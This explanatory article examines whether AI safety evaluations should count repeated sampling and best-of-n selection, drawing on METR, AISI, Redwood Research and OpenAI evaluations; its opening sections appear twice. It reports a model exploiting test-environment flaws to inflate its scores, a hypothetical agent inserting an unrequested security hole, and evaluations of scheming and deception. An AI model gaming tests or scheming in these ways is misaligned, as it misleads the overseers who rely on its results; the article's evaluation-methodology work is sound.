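# Whether AI safety and propensity evaluations should include best-of-n sampling, reranking and repeated attempts

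## How AI systems generate several answers and choose among them

A large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give different answers to the same question. A user who dislikes an answer can press a button to get another, and a company's software can request twenty answers, score them and show only the best. Developers and governments run safety evaluations, which test whether a model can do dangerous things or tends to misbehave. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) observes that most of these evaluations draw one answer or a few for each question. Whether they should draw many answers, and whether they should then choose among them, depends on what the evaluations are for and on some simple probability.

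### Why the answers differ

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z / T), where T is the temperature, which a product's developer or an API user can set. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

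Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the higher-scoring token has a 73% chance of being selected. At 0.5 its chance rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. Raising the temperature therefore makes answers more varied. Each selected token also becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next probabilities, so one different word near the start can lead to a quite different answer.

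At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same answer. In practice, answers from models that companies serve over the internet still vary at that setting, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines.

The choice of temperature can change a test result. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, at several temperatures. For one of the smaller versions, the best temperature was 0.2 when the model had one attempt at each problem and 0.8 when it had a hundred. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied, which helps when only one of many attempts has to be right. So a statement such as "the model does this 1% of the time" applies to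 a particular temperature and prompt.

### What the two kinds of evaluation measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it has help to do its best, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do under stated conditions, such as how often it deceives a user or complies with a harmful request. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system might be able to find the most productive allocation but still hand out responsibilities unfairly because of a bias about age or gender, which a test of its ability alone would miss.

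Capability and propensity are hard to separate in practice. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of evaluation methods, gives the example of truthfulness, which requires a model both to know the facts (a capability) and to report them honestly (a propensity). If a new model makes more true statements than the old one, it may know more without being more honest.

Risk assessment needs tests of both capabilities and propensities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, 2026) justifies testing for each on the grounds that capabilities determine what harm is possible and propensities affect how likely it is. Companies and regulators then use the results to decide whether a model may be sold and with what safeguards.

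When testing for dangerous capabilities, evaluators want to know the most a model can do. They therefore use elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, training or extra computation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists "generating multiple candidate responses and then choosing the best one" as an elicitation technique alongside better prompts and access to a command line.

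## How AI systems generate several answers and choose among them

A large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give different answers to the same question. A user who dislikes an answer can press a button to get another, and a company's software can request twenty answers, score them all and show only the best. Developers and governments run safety evaluations, which test whether a model can do dangerous things or tends to misbehave. Most of these evaluations draw one answer or a few for each question (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). Whether they should draw many answers, and whether they should then pick among them, depends on their purpose and on some simple probability.

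### Why the answers differ

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z / T), where T is the temperature, which a product's developer or an API user can set. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts on the next.

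Suppose a model is choosing between only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the higher-scoring token has a 73% chance of being chosen. At 0.5 its chance rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. Answers therefore become more varied as the temperature rises. Each token also becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next set of probabilities, so one different word near the start can lead to a quite different answer.

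At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the answers should be identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that answers from models served over the internet still vary at that setting.

The choice of temperature can change a test result. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. For one of the smaller versions, the best temperature was 0.2 when the model had one attempt at each problem and 0.8 when it had a hundred. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied, which helps when only one of many attempts has to be right. So a statement such as "the model does this 1% of the time" applies to a particular temperature and prompt.

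### What the two kinds of evaluation measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it has help to do its best, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in software. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do under stated conditions, such as how often it deceives a user or complies with a harmful request. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the most productive allocation but still assign responsibilities unfairly because of a bias about age or gender, and a test of its ability alone would miss this unfairness.

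Capability and propensity are hard to separate in practice. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of evaluation methods, gives the example of truthfulness, which requires a model both to know the facts (a capability) and to report them honestly (a propensity). If a new model makes more true statements than the old one, it may only know more facts and be no more honest.

Risk assessment needs tests of both capabilities and propensities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, 2026) justifies testing for each on the grounds that capabilities determine what harm is possible and propensities affect how likely it is. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards.

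When testing for dangerous capabilities, testers want to know the most a model can do. They therefore use elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, training or extra computation to bring out a model's full ability or range of behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, treats generating several candidate responses and choosing the best one as an ordinary elicitation technique. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, AISI lists it alongside better prompts and access to tools such as a command line.

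Tests of dangerous capability aim to give upper bounds on risk, as Grey and Segerie describe them, but they cannot quite do so because a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or another hundred attempts. A success shows that the model can do at least that much. The Singapore exchange therefore treats the worst behaviour found in a test as only a lower bound on the worst that could happen.

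Propensity evaluations usually report the share of a model's answers, across a collection of prompts, that show the behaviour being tested. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticise this practice because the figure depends so heavily on the mix of situations in the collection. The figure also depends on how testers sample and select the answers.

### Picking one answer from many

Suppose Ana and four friends return from a weekend away, and she asks a chatbot to work out from their receipts what each of them still owes. Ana actually owes €84. She asks the question ten times, each in a new conversation, which is called repeated sampling. Four answers give the correct amount for her, five give €96 because they omit a €12 deposit she paid in advance, and one gives €71.

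Ana, or an app working for her, now needs a selector, meaning some way to choose among the answers. The simplest method is majority voting, which returns the most common answer. Here that is €96, which is wrong. According to *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, voting works well when the correct answer is common but fails when, as here, most attempts converge on the same mistake. Voting also needs answers that can match exactly, so it suits a sum of money but is little use for a letter of apology.

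In best-of-n sampling, the program generates n answers, a selector scores each one, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) describes a version in which each score is a number between 0 and 1. The selector might be a reranker, which orders answers by a learned score. A reranker trained on people's ratings could well prefer a confident, neatly laid out answer of €96 to a clumsily written answer of €84. The selector might instead be a verifier, which checks whether an answer is correct or acceptable. For Ana's problem, the verifier could be a short script that adds up the five friends' payments, including the deposit, and rejects any answer in which the total differs from the receipts. Ana could also read all ten answers and choose one herself.

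The Codex experiments show how much the selector matters, because most of the benefit of extra attempts was lost without a way to recognise a correct program. Codex-S, an improved version of Codex, solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each. Chen and colleagues then generated a hundred attempts per problem. The score rose to 77.5% when unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code does its job, picked the answer. It rose to only 44.5% when the answers were ranked crudely by the average log-probability the model had assigned to their tokens.

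Majority voting can fail to select a correct answer even when one is among the candidates. *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (2025) used fifty candidate answers per problem from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the harder of two groups of problems, majority voting scored 36.4% and best-of-n scored 63.6%.

### Several attempts or one longer attempt

Ana could have used the computation from her ten conversations on a single longer one, in which the model goes through the receipts slowly, checks its sums and corrects itself. AISI's *More compute, more capability* distinguishes serial computation, used in one long attempt, from parallel computation, split across several shorter ones. Both draw on the inference budget, the computation a model may use while working on a task, which testers usually count in tokens.

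McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the two at the same total cost. They gave a model either one attempt with the whole budget or ten attempts with a tenth of it each, and counted a task as solved if any attempt solved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, ten short attempts raised the average score of six models from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the gain was only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten attempts than with one. (The FrontierMath sample had just twelve problems, so the small difference there means little.)

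Each short attempt has to be long enough to make progress. The ten attempts overtook the single attempt at a total of roughly 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath. A description of a test that gives the number of attempts is therefore incomplete unless it also says how many tokens each attempt could use.

Many systems mix the two. A scaffold is software around a model that supplies tools, memory, retries or selection. Grey and Segerie describe one from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. One part writes a prompt, another generates several candidate steps, a third picks the most promising, and a fourth carries it out. The cycle then repeats. From outside, this looks like a single attempt at the task, even though the scaffold chooses among several candidates in every cycle.

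### How small chances add up

Let p be the per-sample rate, the probability that a single answer shows some behaviour. The chance that one answer does not show it is 1 − p. If the answers are independent, the chance that none of n answers shows it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and so the chance of at least one is

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

For a behaviour with a per-sample rate of 1%, the formula gives:

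| Number of answers | Chance of at least one | Average number of occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1 |
| 1,000 | above 99.9% | 10 |

So a tester who draws ten answers will see nothing wrong about nine times out of ten. Angell and colleagues warn that such small samples can give a false sense of security.

The last two columns are easy to confuse. The average number of harmful answers is n × p, which is close to the chance of at least one only when n × p is well below 1. With a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the average is one harmful answer per day, but the chance of at least one is about 63%, as in the third row of the table. Angell and colleagues use this example but approximate the chance of at least one as n × p, which gives 1.

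For a whole set of requests, testers can report an any-of-n harm rate, the share of requests that get at least one harmful answer in n samples. They have to count or calculate it request by request because p differs between requests. A judge, which is a model or a person, labels each answer harmful or harmless.

The corresponding figure for capability is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems on which Codex had single-attempt success rates of 90%, 17% and 0.5%. With a hundred attempts, the probability of at least one success would be practically 100% for the second problem and 39% for the third.

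Testers do not know p, however, and have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. They could make k attempts and note whether any succeeded, but for each problem that yields only a yes or a no, which is a very noisy measurement. Chen and colleagues instead make n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c successes, and compute

**pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)**

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. Ana's ten answers included four correct ones. Of the 120 possible groups of three answers, 20 contain no correct one, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 20/120, or 83%.

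Putting the observed success rate of 40% into the earlier formula gives 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased because its estimates are too low on average over many repetitions, whereas their estimator averages exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k. They used 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@k for values of k up to 100.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the estimator requires the n attempts to be independent draws for the same prompt, and that n should be reasonably large relative to k. If a user types "try again" in the same conversation, the model's earlier answer becomes part of its input, so the attempts are no longer independent.

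Pass@k also depends on someone being able to recognise a success. Chen and colleagues describe it as the result when an oracle that knows the unit tests picks the best of k samples. They contrast this with an autocomplete tool, which has no such tests and should show the programmer only one suggestion.

### Three uses of many samples

When an evaluator draws many answers to estimate a rate, extra samples make the estimate more precise without raising the rate itself. If the true rate is 1%, the standard error is about one percentage point after 100 answers and about 0.1 percentage points after 10,000.

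A user can keep generating answers until one is good enough. The relevant measure is then pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct, or, for a harmful request, the probability that at least one is harmful. Both probabilities rise with each additional attempt.

When a product generates several answers and displays only the one its selector picks, what matters is how often the displayed answer shows the behaviour. That rate depends on both the selector and the model.

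Suppose the model answers Ana's question correctly, with €84, 40% of the time, and otherwise answers €96 (50%) or €71 (10%). An evaluator who scores single answers would report that it is right 40% of the time. If Ana can check the sums and is willing to ask three times, she has a 78% chance of getting a correct answer. An app that takes a majority vote over hundreds of answers will give her the wrong answer, €96, almost every time.

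The gap can be even wider for harmful requests. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, an evaluator who scores single answers would estimate a rate of 1%, but a user who tries ten times has a 9.6% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A product that generates ten answers and shows one could show a harmful answer anywhere from almost never to 9.6% of the time, depending on which answers its selector favours.

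McFadyen and colleagues argue that testers should justify their choices by the goal of the evaluation, the deployment setting or the kind of actor they have in mind. Disagreement about which of these numbers a safety evaluation should report follows much the same lines. One view is that tests should match what a determined misuser could do, with as many attempts and as good a selector as that person could manage. Another is that tests should match the system people will actually use, with whatever sampling and selection the product contains. A third is that testers should measure propensity without any selection, because a rate among selected answers mixes the model's tendencies with those of the selector.

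## The view that tests should match what a determined misuser could do

A developer might argue that a model can be released without special safeguards against hacking because it is not good enough at hacking to need them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes how developers support such a claim. They test the model on tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity, and if it does badly, they conclude that it lacks the ability to cause that kind of harm. The conclusion holds only if people outside the company who might misuse the model cannot get much better performance from it than the testers did.

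People who fail once tend to try again, which raises their chance of succeeding at least once, and an attacker can usually see whether an attempt worked. Retrying is cheap and needs no access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways of improving a finished model, including generating many solutions and choosing between them. It expresses each improvement as the extra training computation that would have raised the score equally. On one mathematics benchmark, letting a verifier choose among 100 answers was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training computation. Preparing the verifier took about 0.05% of the original training computation, and using it made each final answer about 200 times as expensive, or two dollars if an ordinary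 answer costs one cent. By comparison, the paper cites an estimate of $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4.

The 26-fold gain is an estimate based on other researchers' published results, and any single estimate of this kind is quite uncertain. Mathematics also suits this method because answers are easy to mark. But the argument does not need a gain that large. If any customer can raise the score noticeably for a few dollars, a score obtained without that help is not an upper bound on what a misuser could achieve.

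### Which failures count

In 2024, METR published guidelines for estimating what people could get a model to do with a plausible amount of extra work, without requiring testers to do all that work. METR said the estimates should account for this work because someone might steal the model and retrain it, users of a popular product will try many prompts and tools, and a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test.

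Testers begin with basic elicitation. They train the model further to follow instructions and use tools, and they give it a command line and room to reason step by step. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the one that performs best. METR expected AI companies to have better scaffolds than its own, including some that spend more computation on generating good actions.

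The testers then run the model on a set of practice tasks, read through its failures and sort them into three kinds:

- **Spurious failures** have little to do with the model's underlying ability, and a small fix would remove them on nearly any task. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot them.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix. The model might misunderstand a difficult technical concept, for example.
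- **Trade-offs** are easy to fix on one task, but the fix might cause trouble on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, yet telling it to hurry could make it careless elsewhere.

Testers must correct every spurious failure, even one that first appears in the final test, which uses a separate set of tasks. They can fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success. They should make an honest effort to overcome real failures during practice, but any that remain in the final test count against the model. They can treat trade-offs as either spurious or real failures.

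METR classes refusals on ethical grounds as spurious because a little fine-tuning would probably remove them. A tester could therefore record a success on a malware-writing task that the model refused to do. This makes sense if the worry is someone who has stolen the weights and can retrain the model, but a refusal may be a real obstacle for an ordinary customer who can't. In a propensity evaluation, the refusal may be what the tester wants to measure.

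A failure is also spurious if the model submits an answer without checking it, despite having plenty of tokens left. METR suggests fixing this with fine-tuning or a scaffold that reminds the model to check. Much the same reasoning applies when the model writes a broken program, because any user would run it, see it crash and ask for a replacement.

But METR does not tell testers to keep the best of several runs. It treats large differences between runs as a warning. For instance, scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point task might mean that the instructions are ambiguous or that a lucky guess can score well. A misuser who could recognise the 9 would keep only that run.

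Testers can stop practice once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and all the other major types of failure, or once they have tackled the five biggest causes of failure and new ones keep appearing. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team tries to prove them wrong. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and it described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

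METR's current practice is similar. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff fix spurious failures on a small set of tasks, then do six independent runs of each task in a larger set. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Counting a task as solved after any success would give a score of about two thirds. METR instead uses the success rate across runs, which is lower.

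### How much further work adds

METR's guidelines also call for treating the model as more capable than its score suggests. This safety margin allows for later improvements by the developer or by malicious or reckless outsiders.

To get an idea of how large the safety margin should be, METR tested a series of agents on 195 tasks, such as building a simple web server. With a basic scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded at 5% of the tasks. After further training by OpenAI, it succeeded at 30%. METR then added better prompts and more tools, and had the agent generate eight possible actions at every step and take the one scored highest by a reward model that METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings. Together, METR's additions raised the success rate only from 30% to 38%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

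METR tentatively concluded that dramatic gains are hard to achieve once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent. However, METR had only limited access for fine-tuning, and few of the tasks tested dangerous abilities. A more important limitation for repeated attempts is that the tasks did not let an agent submit an answer, learn that it was wrong and submit another. The selector chose among actions within one attempt, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a person could achieve by starting again until something works.

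Later comparisons of scaffolds have given mixed results. METR (2026) found that Claude Code and Codex, coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models, did not do significantly better than METR's own scaffolds. In preliminary results from the same comparison, GPT-5 did better with Triframe, a METR scaffold that rates several candidate actions before each step, while Claude Opus 4.5 did better with a simple loop that takes one action at a time.

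Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found much larger differences. He compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, and the choice of scaffold changed one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. Both findings may be right, with good scaffolds performing similarly and poor ones much worse. In its earlier study, METR noticed that two open-source agents did worse than its own simplest agent with the same model.

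By 2025, METR was allowing for future improvements in a different way. Its main measure had become the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model is expected to complete half the time. In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It then projected the trend forward to a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short to pose the catastrophic risks it was considering, such as AI systems that sustain themselves outside human control.

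METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that a similar, earlier "assurance checklist" for GPT-5 increased METR's confidence in the results. These methods replace only part of the safety margin. The projection covers models that OpenAI might build next, but METR did not assess misuse or make a separate allowance for what outsiders might add to the current model.

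The November report shows how much selection can change a score. METR took the best result that any agent had achieved on each task and calculated that an imaginary agent matching all of them would have a time horizon of about 10 hours. METR warned that this method rewards luck and may include runs in which a model cheated, and it doubted that any real combination of agents could come close with one attempt per task. But a misuser may have many attempts, and if they can tell which ones worked, 2 hours 42 minutes is probably too low a figure.

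Cheating by models has since become a serious problem for anyone who wants an upper bound on their capabilities. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited flaws in the test environment. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither number a robust measurement. An automatic scorer that kept the best of many runs would tend to select those in which the model had cheated undetected.

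### Whom the testers have to outdo

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation aims to put an upper limit on what a person could achieve by modifying the model or interacting with it. Generalization-bounding elicitation does the same for what the model might do if something in its inputs after release triggers dangerous behaviour.

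The argument for selecting the most harmful answer applies to tests for deliberate misuse, because a person who wants help with an attack will discard refusals and useless answers and keep the one that works. An AI agent maintaining a company's software might instead come across an unusual file and insert a security hole that nobody asked for. Testers might need many samples to discover such behaviour, but no user is picking out the worst answer, so a best-of-n result meant to represent a determined attacker would not measure this risk.

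In human-bounding elicitation, a red team plays the part of the real attackers. Redwood Research argues that the test is adequate if the team is more capable than those attackers, which can be judged by comparing their labour and skill. Its example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the likely lone-wolf terrorists and are probably more skilled. Such a team could not outdo the whole machine-learning research community, but it can read the same published methods that a lone terrorist could.

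AISI considers how well different malicious actors can apply elicitation techniques, whether they have the expertise to write good prompts and judge the outputs, and how much computation they can afford. With repeated sampling, a person's budget limits how many answers they can generate, and their expertise determines how well they can choose among them.

Pass@100 measures whether at least one of a hundred answers works, so using it to estimate what a novice could do assumes that the novice can recognise a working answer. It is a reasonable estimate for a novice who wants code that breaks into a practice website and can find out within minutes which answers work. It could be far too high for one who wants a laboratory procedure and may be unable to tell the one sound version from ninety-nine flawed ones. It still has some appeal as a cautious upper bound, since no selector can find a working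 answer among a hundred failures.

States are harder to match because they may have data that evaluators would not. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks, warns that a government may have a private collection of software vulnerabilities to fine-tune the model on.

Outside reviewers have begun to ask companies for this kind of comparison, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also refers to misusers' elicitation abilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies partly on whether they justify that their elicitation matches that of potential threat actors. It gave 75% on this criterion to a company that had linked its effort to those actors' resources but had not specified what it assumed those resources to be.

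### When to stop

However hard testers work, someone can always suggest a better prompt, a new tool or another thousand attempts. Shah and colleagues accept this objection. They agree that elicitation should be comparable to what a motivated bad actor would do, but they see no clear point at which testers have done enough. They think that putting in more effort than any threat actor would, adjusted for quality, is probably too conservative and a poor use of resources, and they call the right amount an open question. Overestimating what a model can do also has drawbacks, because the safeguards that follow can restrict useful applications and slow development.

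The objection is weaker for repeated attempts than for elicitation in general. Testers can't list the scaffolds that people will invent next year, but they can roughly estimate the maximum number of attempts an actor could make. If each attempt costs $2 and the actor has $10,000, the maximum is 5,000.

Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer for improvements that testers cannot foresee, with protective measures starting before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. *Safety case template for frontier AI* likewise recommends conservative thresholds. It also recommends an independent review of the elicitation work, including transcripts of individual runs, so that an outsider can judge whether the testers gave up too early.

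*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies. It recommends that testers elicit capabilities to the level that the evaluation's purpose requires, which is not always the upper limit. It suggests average accuracy for describing typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. Testers can therefore apply a strict test to a model's help with cyberattacks without applying the same test to every question about the model.

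Redwood Research proposes testing a model under conditions that conservatively resemble its current use, then repeating the test as scaffolds and training methods improve. The first test then has to cover only the period until the next one. This works as long as the model stays secure on the developer's servers, where the company can add safeguards or withdraw it. If the weights were released or stolen, the developer could no longer withdraw the model, even if a later test revealed a new danger, so the first test would need a much larger safety margin.

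## The view that tests should match the system that will be deployed

Most people use a language model inside a product that also includes a developer's standing instructions, tools, filters and sometimes a selector, which picks one of several sampled answers. A harmful answer reaches them only if it gets through the whole system. On this view, a safety evaluation should therefore test that whole system, and should include selection if and only if the product uses it.

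The rule applies whether selection makes the result look better or worse. It stops a developer from including a selector when it lowers the harm rate and leaving it out when it raises a score for dangerous capability.

Including a deployed system's checker in a test can change the score considerably. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a new model, reports results on computer-use tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, where a lower score is safer. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 22.0% on its own and 4.3% with Auto-review, a checker that can deny an agent permission to act. The checker made little difference for Astra, which scored 2.4% without it and 1.8% with it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the 4.3% is the better guide for someone using the model in an OpenAI product with the checker switched on, and the 22.0% is the better guide for a company building its own agent on the model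 without a checker.

Testers can match the deployed system only if they know what it consists of. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model is unable to scheme, meaning to secretly pursue its own goals. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffold, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. The safety case covered use inside the company but did not fully specify which teams would use the model, for what, or under what oversight. Google DeepMind was both the developer and the user, so it could have supplied all of this information.

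### Products that make several attempts

OpenAI and Google both sell modes that work on a problem several times in parallel. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the Pro version as the ordinary reasoning model in "a setting that makes use of parallel test time compute". The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro in nearly the same words. By September 2026, OpenAI was offering a Pro version of GPT-6 Astra on its more expensive plans.

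Google's equivalent is Deep Think. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says that it uses parallel thinking to test several hypotheses at once, and Google describes the later Gemini 3 Deep Think similarly. Deep Think seems to merge attempts as well as choose among them. In TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (2025), Google DeepMind researcher Jack Rae describes parallel chains of thought "that can integrate with each other", and the article adds that the system can revise or combine ideas before answering.

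These descriptions omit the number of attempts, what chooses or merges them, and whether safety affects the choice, so outsiders have had to guess. Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in the LessWrong post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, were at first unsure whether Pro was a separate model, a scaffold or something else. They later concluded that it was probably a scaffold. One reader suggested that it collects several reasoning traces and selects the best.

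Outsiders can still test such a mode by sending it questions and judging the answers. But if the results change, they cannot tell whether the company changed the model, the selector or the number of attempts.

### Whether the ordinary model can stand in for the Pro version

OpenAI did not repeat its main safety evaluations of GPT-5 in the Pro setting. It judged that the results for the ordinary reasoning model were "strong proxies" because the underlying model was the same. It made an exception for biology, where the ordinary model was already close to a risk threshold and extra computation might push it over.

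There is a reasonable argument for this policy. If a developer has shown that a model is safe even with a scaffold built by a malicious user, the model should also be safe with the developer's own scaffold. But the argument works only if the tests of the ordinary model included a scaffold at least as good as the one in the product.

The GPT-5.5 results give some idea of how good the proxy is. On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.5 fell below the expert baseline of 80% once OpenAI had excluded refusals, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%. The test has only 60 questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so Pro was one answer above the baseline. On a set of biochemistry tests, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and Pro 39.26%. The previous model had scored 30.97%, so Pro's improvement was about six times as large as GPT-5.5's, but still well short of the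 30-point jump that would have prompted OpenAI to investigate further.

OpenAI already applied its safeguards for high biological capability to GPT-5.5, and these results gave it no reason to change them. The results do show that the proxy can understate capability, but they provide no evidence about whether Pro deceives users or complies with harmful requests at the same rate as the ordinary model.

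Mahajan and a co-author complained that OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, which they considered probably the best system in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk. They thought it highly unlikely that Pro posed such a risk, largely because of OpenAI's other safeguards. They objected because researchers would misjudge what the best available systems could do. They proposed that a team of one to three people outside the companies run a standard set of tests as soon as any major model came out without a substantial system card.

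### What scaffolds do to safety scores

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much safety scores change when a model works inside a scaffold. It analysed 60,112 answers from six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2) on four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and a third benchmark tests for sycophancy, here meaning agreement with whatever opinion the user holds. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench to check that a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

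Each model answered largely the same questions directly and through three scaffolds:

| Set-up | How it works | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers once | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model reasons in a loop and can use simple tools, such as a calculator | 75.1% |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it once | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and merges the results | 68.6% |

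None of these scaffolds uses best-of-n sampling. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each develop one answer, and map-reduce merges answers to different sub-questions. The study therefore shows that the software around a model can change its safety score, but it provides much less evidence about the effect of choosing among complete answers.

Much of the fall under map-reduce came from the format of the questions. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split a question up. The model then answered the parts as open questions, and a final step had to turn those answers into a choice between options. To see how much this mattered, Gringras put the options back into every part for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. The numbers of safe answers were:

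| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Across the five models, map-reduce lost 173 safe answers, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them, or about 60%. This is a rough estimate of the effect of format, because the new prompts also told the model to consider the options. The other 40% may not be a real loss of safety, since splitting up a question can also make the model's reasoning worse.

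Format also mattered without map-reduce. In another experiment, five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of answers that resisted sycophancy was 33.7% in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended. The share of safe answers rose from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ and from 79.3% to 85.0% on TruthfulQA. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open-ended ones, so some of these gaps may be due to the difference in scoring.

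The same experiment included the study's closest equivalent to parallel attempts, in which three calls to the model each received the whole question and a fourth merged their answers. Out of 1,100 open-ended answers, 837 were safe or correct with merging and 843 without it. In multiple-choice form, the total was 772 either way. This is weak evidence that parallel attempts leave safety unchanged, because Gringras set the temperature to 0 wherever a model allowed it. The three calls therefore probably gave nearly the same answer, so merging them could change little. A product that generates varied answers and keeps the one with the highest score could behave quite differently.

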